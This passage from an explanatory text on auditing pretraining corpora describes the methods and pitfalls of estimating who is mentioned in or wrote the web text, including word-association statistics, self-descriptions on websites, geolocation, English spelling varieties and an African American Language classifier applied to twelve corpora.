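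Counting by sentence works better than counting by page, but it can still link a gendered word to the wrong person. "The plumber told her that the boiler was beyond repair" adds a female word to the total for plumbers, even though "her" refers to someone else.

### Measuring which words go together

Thaler and colleagues knew in advance which words they wanted to compare. An auditor who wants to find which words the corpus associates with "elderly" has a harder task, because the words that occur with it most often are "the" and "of", which occur with everything. The auditor can solve this by comparing the number of pages each word shares with "elderly" to the number expected by chance.

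Pointwise mutual information (PMI) does this for two words, x and y. Let p(x) be the share of pages that contain x, p(y) the share that contain y, and p(x, y) the share that contain both. Then:

PMI = ln [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) × p(y) ) ]

If the words are unrelated, the fraction equals 1 and PMI is 0. Normalised PMI (nPMI) divides PMI by −ln p(x, y), giving a scale from −1 for words that never share a page to 1 for words that appear only together.

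In an invented corpus of one million pages, 10,000 contain "elderly" and 2,000 contain "dementia". If the two words occurred independently, 1% of the "dementia" pages, or 20, would also contain "elderly". The actual number is 500, which is 25 times as many. PMI is ln 25, or 3.22. The share of pages with both words is 0.0005, and −ln 0.0005 is 7.60, so nPMI is 3.22 / 7.60, or 0.42. The table adds three other words from the same corpus.

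| Word | Pages with the word | Pages also with "elderly" | Expected by chance | PMI | nPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| care | 100,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1.39 | 0.25 |
| dementia | 2,000 | 500 | 20 | 3.22 | 0.42 |
| football | 50,000 | 250 | 500 | −0.69 | −0.08 |
| a rare misspelling | 2 | 2 | 0.02 | 4.61 | 0.35 |

Ranking by raw count would put "care" first, and ranking by PMI would put the misspelling first, based on only two pages. Normalising PMI moves "dementia" to the top, but the misspelling still ranks above "care", so auditors normally also ignore words below a minimum count.

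Díaz and colleagues found that the words most associated with "elderly" in C4 were "dementia", "ageing", "older", "alzheimer" and "frail". "Ageing" was associated with "wrinkles" and "collagen". The most common topics for these terms included medical literature, assisted living and skin care. Older people therefore seem to appear in C4 largely as patients or as customers for anti-ageing products.

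Some of the associations have more mundane explanations. One of the top words for "old age" was "ripe", presumably from the phrase "ripe old age". "Degeneration" may appear because of age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease. A page that advises families on dementia is useful to older people, so deleting it to weaken the association between old age and dementia would not help them. Díaz and colleagues mention filtering as an option for particular words such as "frail", but warn that older people already have little representation.

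One suggested remedy for the gender imbalance is to duplicate text with its pronouns swapped. This would equalize the number of female and male pronouns but add no pages written by women, so an auditor interested in who wrote the text should not count it as an improvement.

### Words with more than one meaning

In *ROBBIE*'s sample of Common Crawl, 14.5% of documents contain "old", which makes it the most common age term by some distance. But consider three sentences:

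- "My neighbour is old and lives alone."
- "My daughter is six years old."
- "We replaced the old boiler."

A word count treats all three as mentions of old age, though only the first is one. "Black" and "white" cause the same problem, as in "a black coat" or "white wine". They are the most common racial terms in *ROBBIE*'s list, appearing in 7.7% and 8.7% of documents, and *ROBBIE* suggests that they often refer to colours. The same doubt applies to NVIDIA's finding that "White" is the most frequent ethnic term, unless someone checked the context.

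Meta dealt with this by leaving "white", "black" and "straight" out of its published lists of the top five terms in each category. That avoids counting phrases like "a black coat", but it also leaves out most references to Black and white people. "European" then became the top term for race and ethnicity, though it doesn't refer to anyone's race in sentences like "the European Parliament voted on Tuesday".

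Meta's category totals still seem to include the ambiguous words. Meta reports that 6.7% of documents contain a term for sexual orientation, but the percentages for the top five terms, led by "gay", add up to only about 30% of those documents. At least 70% must have matched on other terms, very likely including "straight" in sentences such as "go straight on at the lights". The 6.7% figure is probably several times too high.

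A more precise method is to search for phrases. Elazar and colleagues combined racial words with nouns such as "man", "woman" and "people", so that "a black woman" matches but "a black coat" does not. However, this method misses "She is Black and grew up in Leeds", which a search for "black" alone would match.

### Majorities that go unnamed

Writers tend to mention a characteristic when they think readers would not assume it. A reporter may write "a female surgeon" but rarely "a male surgeon", because "surgeon" suggests a man to many readers. Linguists call the form that needs an extra word "marked". This habit probably explains why both *ROBBIE* and *Llama 2* found "female" in more documents than "male" (3.5% against 2.7% in the Common Crawl sample), even though documents with "he" far outnumbered documents with "she". NVIDIA found the opposite, perhaps because it counted words such as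 "man" as references to "male".

The effect can be large. In an invented corpus of 1,000 pages, each about one person, writers name the person's sexual orientation on 2% of the pages about straight people and 50% of the pages about gay people.

| | Pages about them | Pages that name their orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Straight people | 900 | 18 |
| Gay people | 100 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 68 |
| Gay people's share | 10% | 74% |

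An auditor who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that gay people dominate the corpus. If writers came to regard being gay as unremarkable and named it on only 10% of the pages about gay people, the share would drop to 36%, although the number of those pages would not change.

All five of Meta's top terms for sexual orientation refer to LGBTQ+ people. One reason may be that writers often leave the majority group unnamed, as in the invented corpus. Another is that Meta removed the term "straight". The result therefore doesn't show that LGBTQ+ people are well represented. Correcting for unnamed majorities would require knowing how often writers name each group, which means reading a sample of pages about people whose group is known from other sources.

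Texts mention many people without using any listed word. "Anna Kowalska repaired the boiler," for example, has no pronoun or identity term. A reader would probably guess from the name that Anna is a woman, but names are a different proxy with errors of their own.

### Other times, languages and countries

Terms for age go out of date, as terms for disability do. A list with "elderly" and "senior" would miss a 1950s page about "a home for the aged". Adding old terms improves the count but can affect how people read the results. For example, Díaz and colleagues describe "transsexual" as generally derogatory, but on an older page it may be the word a person chose for herself. An auditor can search for such terms without using them as the names of groups in the report.

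Pronoun counts also depend on the language. Finnish has one word, "hän", for both "he" and "she", so "Hän on lääkäri" can mean "He is a doctor" or "She is a doctor". Turkish "o" works the same way. In French, the word for "his" or "her" agrees with the thing owned, so "sa voiture" could be his car or her car, and counting "sa" as female would be wrong. Spanish speakers often omit the subject pronoun. The ratio of "he" to "she" therefore works as a measure only in English and some other languages. Translating Finnish pages into English first would not solve the problem, because the translator would have to pick a gender that the original does not give.

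Categories from one country can also fail on text from another country in the same language. In Britain "Asian" usually suggests a family from South Asia, while in the United States it often suggests East Asia. A list based on the US census would miss the Nigerian ethnic group in "Igbo traders closed their shops". "American Indian" would match two of the top terms on Meta's nationality list, "american" and "indian", though the phrase doesn't refer to people from India.

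This makes it hard to interpret the Western skew that Meta reports. "American" appears in 69% of the documents that contain any nationality term, and "Christian" is the most common religious term. Much of the skew must be real, since Meta was examining English text. But phrases like "American cheese" push the 69% figure up, while Americans writing for other Americans may have no reason to mention nationality, which would push it down. A useful check would be to ask people from several countries to draw up their own lists of terms and to run every list on the same sample. If the ranking of groups changes from list to list, it depends partly on which terms were chosen.

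## Using what site owners say about themselves

Word counts describe the people a text mentions. An auditor who wants to know about authors can instead look for pages where they introduce themselves. If a retired nurse's blog has an "About me" page that gives her former job and home town, the auditor can attach both details to every other page on the blog.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset of the same name, which contains self-descriptions from 10.3 million websites, each paired with another page from the same site. The self-description supplies the labels, and the other page is a sample of what the owner publishes.

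### From an about page to a label

The team started with 24 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023 and kept pages that a language classifier scored above 0.5 for English. They then looked for web addresses ending in "about", "about-me", "about-us" or "bio". If a site had several such pages, they dropped the site because they could not tell which page described its main creator.

The first label separates individuals from organisations. The page's address often distinguishes them, since "about-me" suggests a person and "about-us" a company. For pages called just "about", Lucy and colleagues trained a classifier on 10,000 "about-me" pages and 10,000 "about-us" pages. The classifier used the frequency of pronouns such as "I" and "we", the number of people's names relative to the page's length, and the number of different first names.

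The classifier had an F1 score of 89.2 out of 100. F1 combines precision, the share of pages assigned to a group that belong to it, with sensitivity, the share of the group's pages that the classifier finds. The test pages all had addresses that revealed the correct group, so the score could be lower on plain "about" pages, where the classifier is needed. A small firm whose page tells the founder's life story is a typical hard case.

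About three quarters of the sites (7.7 million) turned out to belong to organisations, which have no age or gender to record.

The team extracted social roles, including jobs, hobbies and family positions, for the 2.6 million individuals. The researchers labelled 1,000 sentences by hand and trained a language model to mark only the role words that people apply to themselves. The model should pick out three roles from "I am a retired nurse, a knitter and a grandmother". Searching for a list of role words would not work well, because "I treat every customer as a friend" doesn't mean that the writer is a customer.

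This model's F1 score was 0.898 out of 1. Its sensitivity was 0.945 and its precision was 0.856, so about one in seven of the words it marked was wrong. It found at least one role on 77.7% of individuals' about pages.

To assign countries, the team used a geoparser, a program that finds place names and matches them to a database. It uses the surrounding words to distinguish, for example, Alexandria in Virginia from Alexandria in Egypt. The team assigned each site the country that its about page referred to most often. This gave a country for 63.2% of sites, whereas country domains such as .uk would have covered only 10.38%.

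Lucy and colleagues report an accuracy of 91.0% for these country labels, but this measures only whether the program matched a place named on the page to the right country. A company may mention a country because it ships goods there. When the researchers checked 200 pages by hand, only 79.46% of the sites with a country came from, or were based in, the one they mentioned most. About one label in five is therefore wrong about where the owner is, though the sample was small enough that this estimate could be off by several percentage points.

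AboutMe has no labels for race or gender. The researchers explain that about pages state these less often and that trying to measure them could mislabel people. They preferred to extract what owners wrote rather than infer what owners left out. They did search for people who use newer pronouns such as "xe" and found about 21 sites among the 10.3 million. That is a minimum, because they checked whether the matches were right but not how many they had missed.

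### When one group discloses more than another

Explicit statements can still mislead, because some groups make them more often than others. In AboutMe, the model marked "mother" as a role 76,335 times and "mom" 68,985 times, which puts both among the 50 most common roles. "Father" and "dad" are not on that list, so each was marked fewer than 45,000 times. Women may own more of these sites, or they may mention their children more often than men do.

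Self-descriptions can distort a group's share when some groups state their age more often than others. In an invented example, people aged 65 or over own 2,000 of 10,000 personal sites, or 20%. Of them, 40% state their age, but only 20% of younger owners do. An auditor who counts only the owners who state their age finds 800 older owners and 1,600 younger ones, and reports that older people own 33% of the sites.

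The size of the error depends on the group's true share, s, and on r, the group's disclosure rate divided by everyone else's:

measured share = r × s / (r × s + 1 − s)

When r is 2, a true share of 5% looks like 10%, and a true share of 50% looks like 67%. The auditor in the example knows neither s nor r. If she can assume only that neither group discloses more than twice as often as the other, a measured share of 33% could come from any true share between 20% and 50%. To narrow that range, she would need to know how often each group discloses, for example from a survey of site owners.

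A change in what site owners disclose can also look like a change in who is online. If older owners disclosed their age as rarely as younger owners do, their measured share would drop from 33% to 20%.

### People without a page of their own

AboutMe leaves out people who have no website, however much they write elsewhere. A newspaper's about page describes the company, not its reporters or the readers who comment on its articles. Forum members are missing for the same reason.

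AboutMe treats each hostname, the first part of a web address, as one site, so a blog on a blogging platform can be included if it has its own hostname. If thousands of bloggers share one hostname, their about pages all become candidates for the same site, and the rule against multiple candidates would exclude them all.

People's work also affects whether they have a website. The page counts in Lucy and colleagues' filter results imply about 31,000 sites by people who call themselves realtors (American estate agents) and about 1,100 by people who call themselves cleaners. Realtors need to attract clients, whereas many cleaners work for a company, and it is the company that has the website. The most common family of occupations in AboutMe is arts, design, entertainment, sports and media, where self-promotion is also part of the job.

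Other owners have a site but reveal little about themselves. The model that identifies roles found none for 22.3% of individuals, and the geoparser found no country for 36.8% of all sites. The initial English filter had already removed the sites of an unknown number of people whose English the classifier did not recognise.

AboutMe counts every site once, whatever its size, so its figures are shares of owners rather than of pages or words. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (*Organize the Web*, 2025) counted 18,500 sites with more than 1,000 pages and 14.7 million with fewer in a 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl.

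### What ten filters removed

Lucy and colleagues built AboutMe to test filters rather than to estimate each group's share of the web. Uneven disclosure is less of a problem for such a test, because comparing how often a filter removes nurses' and lawyers' pages requires typical pages from both groups, but not the right proportion of nurses to lawyers. The comparison still assumes that nurses who describe themselves online write much like nurses who don't.

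The researchers tested six quality filters and four classifiers that identify English, all based on methods developers had used for earlier models. Four of the quality filters score a page by its resemblance to reference text, such as Wikipedia or pages linked from Reddit. A fifth measures how well a small language model trained on Wikipedia predicts the page. The sixth is a set of rules from DeepMind's Gopher model, which require, for example, at least 50 words and at least two of eight common words such as "the" and "with". For filters that give scores, they tested the effects of keeping only the top 10% of pages and of removing only the bottom 10%.

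The Gopher rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals', although the researchers had expected organisations to do better because they can afford editors. The difference was larger for a classifier trained on Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. Keeping only the 10% of pages it scored highest raised individuals' share from 25% to 37%. Part of the difference comes from online shops, whose pages are often short and repetitive. But under nearly every filter, individuals' pages still tended to score higher than organisations' pages on the same topic.

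Topic had a strong effect on the quality scores. When the same classifier removed the bottom 10% of all pages, it removed 33% of home inspectors' pages. When it kept the top 10%, it kept 37% of game developers' pages. Pages by people in occupations that Americans rate as less prestigious also scored lower under five of the six quality filters, but the correlations were only 0.17 to 0.23. Prestige accounts for about 3% to 5% of the variation in average scores between occupations.

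Newer filters also change the mix of topics. Wettig and colleagues studied FineWeb-Edu, a filter that scores pages for educational value, and found that copying only its mix of topics and formats, without using its scores for individual pages, gave up to 84% of the filter's improvement in model performance. A filter that works largely by changing topics will probably also change the mix of occupations among the remaining authors.

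Several filters gave low scores to pages from Asia. One language classifier, CLD2, removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. This partly reflects topic, since 29.2% of the Eastern Asian sites fell into one low-scoring topic group, equipment and production. But all four language classifiers still scored Asian pages lowest after the researchers adjusted for topic, page length and type of owner. The researchers examined the rejected paragraphs and found two causes. Some paragraphs were in English but full of unfamiliar names of products, people and places. Others were in another language, often because the page repeated its content in translation.

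The study found no significant link between a country's income and its filter scores. Three filters showed weak correlations, which disappeared when the researchers left out China. But the researchers measured income by total gross domestic product, and India's total is among the world's largest although its income per person is low. The test therefore can't rule out that filters remove more pages from countries where people are poor.

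### Finding out where a page comes from

Location is easier to recover than most attributes because a site's domain, publisher or spelling may indicate it even if the owner never mentions it. These clues can point to very different locations.

*Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora* (Dunn and Adams, 2020) used country domains to locate 16.65 billion words from Common Crawl. It had to exclude .com, which isn't tied to a country, and domains such as .ai and .tv, which sites use for reasons unrelated to location. Eastern Europe, with 2.4% of the world's population, supplied 27.4% of the words, while North America supplied only 1.4%. In AboutMe, about half of the sites with a country are North American. Part of the gap arises because AboutMe covers only English, but much of it must arise because American sites tend to use .com.

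Dunn and Adams found a correlation of only 0.49 between a country's population and its amount of text, even after adjusting for internet access. They take a .ca address to mean that a page was written in Canada, by someone who may have been born anywhere.

Some publishers are easy to assign to a country. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents 118 million state media articles, found by matching a list of outlets' domains against FineWeb and FineWeb2. The country is reliable for the outlet but not necessarily for the writer, since a foreign correspondent or a translator may have written the article.

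Place names in the text are weaker evidence because they may describe only the subject. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) identified countries from image captions in several datasets. The United States led in four of them, but Iceland led in CC12M. The paper suggests that repeated content or the way the dataset was collected may be responsible. An auditor who assumed that captions were written in the places they mention would conclude that Iceland, with about 400,000 people, produced more of CC12M's captions than any other country.

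### National varieties of English

Spelling and vocabulary are clues that remain after text extraction. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026), Nayeem and Rafiei compared American and British English using 1,813 pairs of words, such as "color" and "colour" or "elevator" and "lift". For each pair, they divided the count of the American form by the combined count of both forms.

They also developed DiAlign, a method that scores whole texts. It splits a text into sequences of two to five words and discards those that contain names or consist only of very common words. It then looks up how often each remaining sequence occurs in American and in British books.

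Suppose two sequences remain. "At the weekend" is eight times as common in British books, and "color of" is four times as common in American ones. (These frequencies are invented.) DiAlign takes the base-2 logarithm of each ratio, which gives 3 for the British phrase and 2 for the American one. It then multiplies each logarithm by a weight, which is the difference between the two frequencies divided by their sum. The weights are 7/9 and 3/5, so the British phrase scores 2.33 and the American one 1.2. DiAlign raises the American score by half, to 1.8, because "color" is on the list of pairs. The American share of the total is 1.8 / (1.8 + 2.33), or 44%, so DiAlign classifies the text as British.

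The last column of the table shows the percentage of documents in each corpus that DiAlign classified as American, based on a sample of 10,000.

| Corpus | Spelling pairs | Vocabulary pairs | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus | 87% | 75% | 80% |
| Wikipedia | 73% | 61% | 72% |
| C4 | 75% | 67% | 74% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 77% | 68% | 74% |
| RedPajama (sample) | 76% | 66% | 72% |
| Dolma (sample) | 77% | 68% | 75% |

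American words also led in 21 datasets that developers use after pretraining, for example to teach models to follow instructions, making up 76.17% of the matched words. Nayeem and Rafiei then asked ten models from 2024 and early 2025 to answer questions in English, without specifying which variety. Depending on the model, between 66% and 79% of the answers were American. This is consistent with models reproducing the balance of their data, though they did not test the idea by retraining a model on different data.

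Some word pairs don't reliably distinguish British from American English. Oxford University Press uses "-ize" spellings, which the list treats as American, and British programmers write "program". "Lift the lid" would count as a British mention of an elevator. These errors affect both varieties but may not cancel out.

DiAlign was 93.18% accurate on 1,500 news texts, half from the BBC and half from HuffPost, an American news site. The two outlets also differ in topics and house style, so the accuracy could be lower on ordinary web pages. *The WiLI benchmark dataset for written language identification* (2018) reports that the best system in a 2014 competition distinguished American from British English only 63.94% of the time, compared with 95.60% for Brazilian and European Portuguese. The English figure is probably too low, because some of the English texts had the wrong labels, according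 to *Discriminating Similar Languages* (2016).

People also find it hard to identify which variety of English a text is written in. For *Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English* (Srirag, Painter and colleagues, 2024), two members of the research team labelled online reviews as Australian, British or Indian English, or as "cannot say". Their agreement was 0.191, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They were better at recognising Indian reviews, but often could not tell Australian from British ones.

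Many short texts have no national features. "The bus was late again" could come from Leeds, Lagos or Chicago. *Common Ground, Diverse Roots* (2024) describes a dataset with a "both or neither" label for such cases. An audit should include this label too, because a method that must choose between two varieties will assign the bus sentence to one of them.

A document's variety of English also doesn't establish which country it came from. Nayeem and Rafiei point out that British conventions are influential in India, Nigeria, Australia and elsewhere, so the 26% of C4 documents classified as British did not all come from Britain. American English is also used outside the United States. Among AboutMe sites with a country, 46% are American, well below the American English share of words or documents in any of the six corpora. The datasets are too different for an exact comparison, but many people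 outside the United States probably write "color", whether by choice or because their spelling checker suggests it.

Adding more varieties does not fully solve this. *Modeling Global Syntactic Variation in English Using Dialect Classification* (2019) gave a country its own variety only if both the Common Crawl and Twitter data from that country contained at least 15 million words of English. Writers from any other country would have to be assigned to another country's variety.

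### What a country reveals about age, gender and race

Even with reliable country labels, an auditor can't usefully apply census figures to estimate how much of a corpus was written by women. Women make up about half the population of most countries, so the estimate would be about 50% for almost any corpus, including one written entirely by men.

Age varies more between countries. People aged 65 or over are roughly 30% of Japan's population and 3% of Nigeria's, so a corpus with more Japanese pages would appear to have older authors. This estimate assumes that people who write web pages have the same age distribution as their country's population. If few older people in Japan publish online, the estimated share of older authors will be far too high, and the error can't be detected from the country labels.

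Race is also difficult to assign because a site connected with a country may not belong to local people or address them. Among the sites that Lucy and colleagues assigned to Northern Africa, the most common topic was travel, at 9%. They suggest such sites may be written for outsiders. A Moroccan guide or a copywriter in London could have written a tour company's page about Marrakesh.

More precise locations would help where people of different races live in different neighbourhoods. However, the geoparser identified the exact place correctly for only 63% of the place names that annotators had marked, and an about page may name a city but not a district. Within the United States, neither the country label nor spelling separates Black authors from white ones, since both groups learn American spelling at school.

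## Identifying a group by its dialect

Grammar can sometimes give a clue to an author's race where spelling does not. Many African Americans speak a variety of English that linguists call African American Language (AAL), African American English or African American Vernacular English. It follows rules, like any other variety. "He be walking to school" means that he usually walks to school, not that he is walking there now, and "she fun" omits the "is" that standard English requires. Not all African Americans use AAL, and some people who use it are not African American. A program that recognised these features might still find text by Black authors on pages with no name or photograph.

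### A classifier built from tweets and census figures

*Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016) introduced the classifier that later audits of web corpora adopted. The researchers worked with Twitter messages, which rarely state the writer's race and often appear under an invented name. Some messages include the coordinates of the phone that sent them, so the researchers used the sender's neighbourhood as a stand-in for race.

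The researchers began with an archive of 16 billion public tweets from 2013. About 90 million of these had coordinates inside a US census block group, a small area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. They dropped retweets, tweets with links and accounts with 1,000 or more followers, because they wanted casual conversation. This left 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users.

For each tweet, they looked up what share of the block group's residents were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, then averaged these shares over all of a user's tweets. Someone who sent half her tweets from an area that was 60% Black and half from one that was 20% Black would have an average Black share of 40%.

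The model then learns four vocabularies, one for each group. A vocabulary here is a list of about 190,000 words with a probability for each. The model treats every message as a mixture of the four and assumes that an author's mixtures tend to resemble the make-up of her neighbourhoods. It assigns each word in each message to one vocabulary, then goes through all the words again and again, revising the assignments. At each step, the probability of assigning a word to vocabulary k is proportional to:

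(how common the word is in vocabulary k) × (n_k + 10 × c_k) / (n + 10)

Here n is the number of other words in the message, n_k is how many of them are currently in vocabulary k, and c_k is group k's share of the author's neighbourhoods. The researchers chose the number 10, which controls how strongly the census figures affect the result.

Suppose a tweet has nine other words, three of them currently assigned to the African American vocabulary and five to the white one, and the author's neighbourhoods are 40% Black and 50% white. The second factor is 7/19 for the African American vocabulary and 10/19 for the white one. If we ignore the other two vocabularies, a word equally common in both has a 41% chance of being assigned to the African American one. A spelling 20 times as common in the African American vocabulary has a 93% chance. Distinctive words can therefore outweigh the census figures,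 and a tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood gets a low score if its words are typical of other places.

An early version had only two categories, African American and everyone else, and Spanish words ended up in the African American vocabulary. When the researchers used four categories, the Spanish words moved to the Asian vocabulary, which became partly a catch-all for foreign languages. The researchers therefore trust only the African American and white vocabularies.

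Blodgett and colleagues checked whether the model had found AAL and not just local slang by looking for features linguists had already described. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAL pronunciation, such as "talmbout" for "talking about", 30 were at least as common in the African American vocabulary as elsewhere. The exception was "brotha", which seems to have passed into general use. The use of "be" in phrases like "he be walking" was about 12 times as common in tweets by users with high African American scores as in those by users with high white scores.

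### What the score means

The trained model can score any text from its words alone, without a location, so auditors can apply it to web pages. In the notes to *twitteraae*, slanglab's public release of the model, the researchers describe the score as an estimate of the proportion of words in the text that come from a vocabulary associated with a group. Although the score is usually called a probability, they rule out reading it as the chance that the author belongs to the group, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the author is Black.

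Two of their examples show the difference. "Hello there" gets an African American score of 0.17, though nothing in it indicates who wrote it. The slang abbreviation "af", typed three times, gets 0.84, though it contains no grammar.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested the score on tweets from survey participants who had reported their race. The correlation between the score and being African American was only 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. The correlation is probably weak partly because tweets are short.

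Predictions are more accurate with longer samples of writing. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar (2018), in *User-Level Race and Ethnicity Predictors from Twitter Text*, collected those survey answers from people with more than 100 tweets each. They trained new models on tweets scored by Blodgett and colleagues and tested the models on the survey participants. Given one African American user and one other user, the better of these models scored the African American user higher 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their own best model, which was trained on the survey answers and also used surnames, did so 88% of the time. A web page usually contains much less text per author than a Twitter history.

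Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar list several weaknesses of labels based on location: census figures go out of date, people tweet away from home, and those who share their location differ from those who don't. African Americans were also over-represented on Twitter in its early years, according to *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017), so neighbourhood figures would tend to understate how many users were Black.

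Place and dialect are nonetheless linked. Masis, Eggleston and colleagues studied AAL grammar on Twitter and found that the relative size of an area's African American population explained most of the geographic variation, though region and urbanisation also contributed. Because this pattern is across areas, a particular person's use of the grammar, or lack of it, does not establish whether they are Black.

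### AAL in twelve corpora

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest audit of AAL in pretraining data in *Data Caricatures*. They ran the Twitter classifier on 12 mainly English corpora and flagged a document as AAL if the African American vocabulary had the highest of the four scores. For four very large corpora, they used 250-gigabyte samples.

| Corpus | Flagged documents | Share of documents |
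|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 684,099 | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 3,119,429 | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 1,143,244 | 0.12% |
| The Pile | 109,333 | 0.08% |
| C4 | 280,604 | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | 2,684 | 0.03% |
| Dolmino | 53,937 | 0.03% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 10,470 | 0.03% |
| Olmo-mix (sample) | 317,178 | 0.02% |
| DCLM-Baseline (sample) | 11,673 | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 63,189 | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 15,907 | 0.0009% |

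The researchers report a range of 0.007% to 0.18% for the corpora other than FineWeb-Edu, which they treat as a baseline because its builders kept only educational pages. Two of the percentages do not match the counts beside them. The RedPajama-v2 sample has 176 million documents, so its count of 684,099 is 0.39% of the total, and the Olmo-mix count works out to 0.13%. Averaging over files of different sizes might explain the mismatch. Either way, the share is well below 1% in every corpus.

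Deas and colleagues conclude that AAL is under-represented compared with US demographics. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) puts the number of speakers at more than 30 million, which is roughly 9% of the US population. A share of people is not directly comparable with a share of documents, and many pages in these corpora come from other countries. But even if only half of the pages were American, speakers' share of the relevant population would be more than 20 times the highest published figure for AAL's share of documents.

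### What the annotators found

A flagged document may not contain any AAL. To find out how many do, Deas and colleagues recruited three native AAL speakers with backgrounds in linguistics as annotators. The annotators judged 1,054 texts flagged in C4. Their agreement on whether a text had AAL features was good, at 0.75 out of 1.

The first three columns of the table are the published figures. Multiplying the second by the third gives an estimate of how many texts really have AAL features.

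| Classifier score | C4 texts | With AAL features | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% | 18,743 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% | 4,687 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% | 1,585 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% | 285 |
| Above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% | 28 |
| All | 60,204 | 42% | about 25,300 |

More than half of the texts in these bands are false positives, and the classifier is wrong most often where its score is highest. Many of the texts without AAL features were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as "Lil Wayne". Such a list can consist almost entirely of words from the African American vocabulary, while a real sentence in AAL also needs many words that everyone uses. Blodgett and colleagues had found a weaker form of this pattern on Twitter, where AAL constructions were most frequent at scores of 0.7 to 0.8 and rarer above that.

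Raising the threshold normally makes a classifier more precise, and many studies use only texts that score 0.8 or more. In C4, that threshold would leave 1,042 texts, about 30% of which have AAL features. It would discard nearly all of the real AAL and be less precise than a lower threshold.

The 42% is a rough figure. The 0.5–0.6 band holds 70% of the documents in the table, but only about a tenth of the judged texts, roughly 105, came from it because the researchers deliberately sampled more high-scoring texts. Allowing for random error alone, the true figure could be from about 35% to 49%. The 42% may also be slightly too high for C4 itself, because a quarter of the judged texts came from a version of C4 without its word blocklist, where AAL was more common among the flagged texts.

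A larger gap is that the table covers only 60,204 of the 280,604 flagged documents. The other 220,400 scored below 0.5, and the annotators judged none of them. The share of C4 with AAL would be 0.007% if none of these documents had AAL features and 0.067% if all of them did. The published 0.07% is therefore close to the most that the flagged documents could support.

### Lyrics, advertisers and other dialects

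Even text with AAL features may not be the everyday writing of an AAL speaker. For 51% of the C4 texts with such features, the annotators thought a native speaker was unlikely to be the author. If the same share holds for the 25,300 texts above, native speakers probably wrote about 12,400 of them, or one in five of all the texts in the table. This estimate may be too low, since annotators in an earlier study judged 21% of human-written AAL texts to be unnatural or probably not human.

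Most of the doubtful texts (70%) did not look as if a person had written them. Others came from company accounts on social media that imitated AAL to sell something, as in "Ball out by clicking the link below". Still others were forum posts with so many AAL features that they read like exaggerated imitations.

Song lyrics are another large source. About 12% of the flagged C4 documents share a sequence of at least eight tokens with a collection of hip hop lyrics. Deas and colleagues regard this as a minimum because the method misses lyrics with altered spelling. But an everyday phrase can be eight tokens long, so some of the matches may be coincidences. Many hip hop artists speak AAL, but they write lyrics for performance, and a model trained on those lyrics will not necessarily learn how the same people talk to a doctor or write to a landlord.

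The classifier also labels other varieties of English as AAL. One text contains the words "An make us shame cuz we no mo husban", which is Hawaiian Creole and appears to come from a Bible translation. The classifier has no vocabulary for Hawaiian Creole, so it assigns the text to the closest of its four vocabularies. One published example of lyrics looks like Nigerian Pidgin. An audit that treated AAL as a label for African Americans would count a Hawaiian translator and a Nigerian singer as members of the group.

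The annotators also judged that about 29% of the AAL texts in C4 would be inappropriate for a language model to produce and that about 25% reinforced stereotypes. They had no detailed definitions, and their agreement was low on appropriateness (0.19) and no better than chance on stereotypes (−0.02), so those percentages depend heavily on who the annotators were.

### Filters that prefer mainstream English

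Deas and colleagues then tested whether filters help explain the scarcity. They took 235,490 documents from RedPajama-v2 with an African American score of at least 0.8 and an equal number with a white score of at least 0.8. They call the language of the second set White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans that schools and newspapers treat as standard. They scored both sets with 16 filters for language, toxicity or quality. Thirteen of the filters gave the AAL documents lower average scores, so those filters would be more likely to remove them.

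It isn't clear how much of this is a reaction to dialect. The researchers selected the AAL documents with a threshold of 0.8, and only about 30% of the C4 texts that met the same threshold had AAL features. If the RedPajama-v2 documents are similar, many are lists of artists' names, and a quality filter ought to reject those. The AAL documents were also about a third shorter on average, and some filters may penalise short texts.

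The evidence on language filters is cleaner. Blodgett and colleagues found that a popular language identifier classed 13.2% of tweets by users with high African American scores as non-English, compared with 7.6% for users with high white scores. They read samples of the rejected tweets and found that almost all were in English.

In a second experiment, Deas and colleagues tested the 16 filters on AAL from known sources. Eleven gave higher scores to transcripts of interviews with AAL speakers than to tweets or hip hop lyrics. The transcripts are the most natural AAL of the three, but the web contains few of them. The researchers suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter. The experiment included no matching transcripts of white speakers, so it cannot show whether the filters treat the two groups' speech equally.

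### From "little AAL" to "few Black authors"

To conclude from the low counts that Black people wrote very little of these corpora, one must assume that the counts are close to the true amount of AAL, that Black authors usually write in AAL online, and that AAL text comes from Black authors.

Given the false alarms, the counts may be too high, but they may also be too low, because nobody has measured how much AAL the classifier missed. If one in 1,000 of C4's other documents contained AAL, that would be about 365,000 documents, more than the classifier flagged. At that rate, annotators would have to read 10,000 unflagged documents to find about ten that contain AAL.

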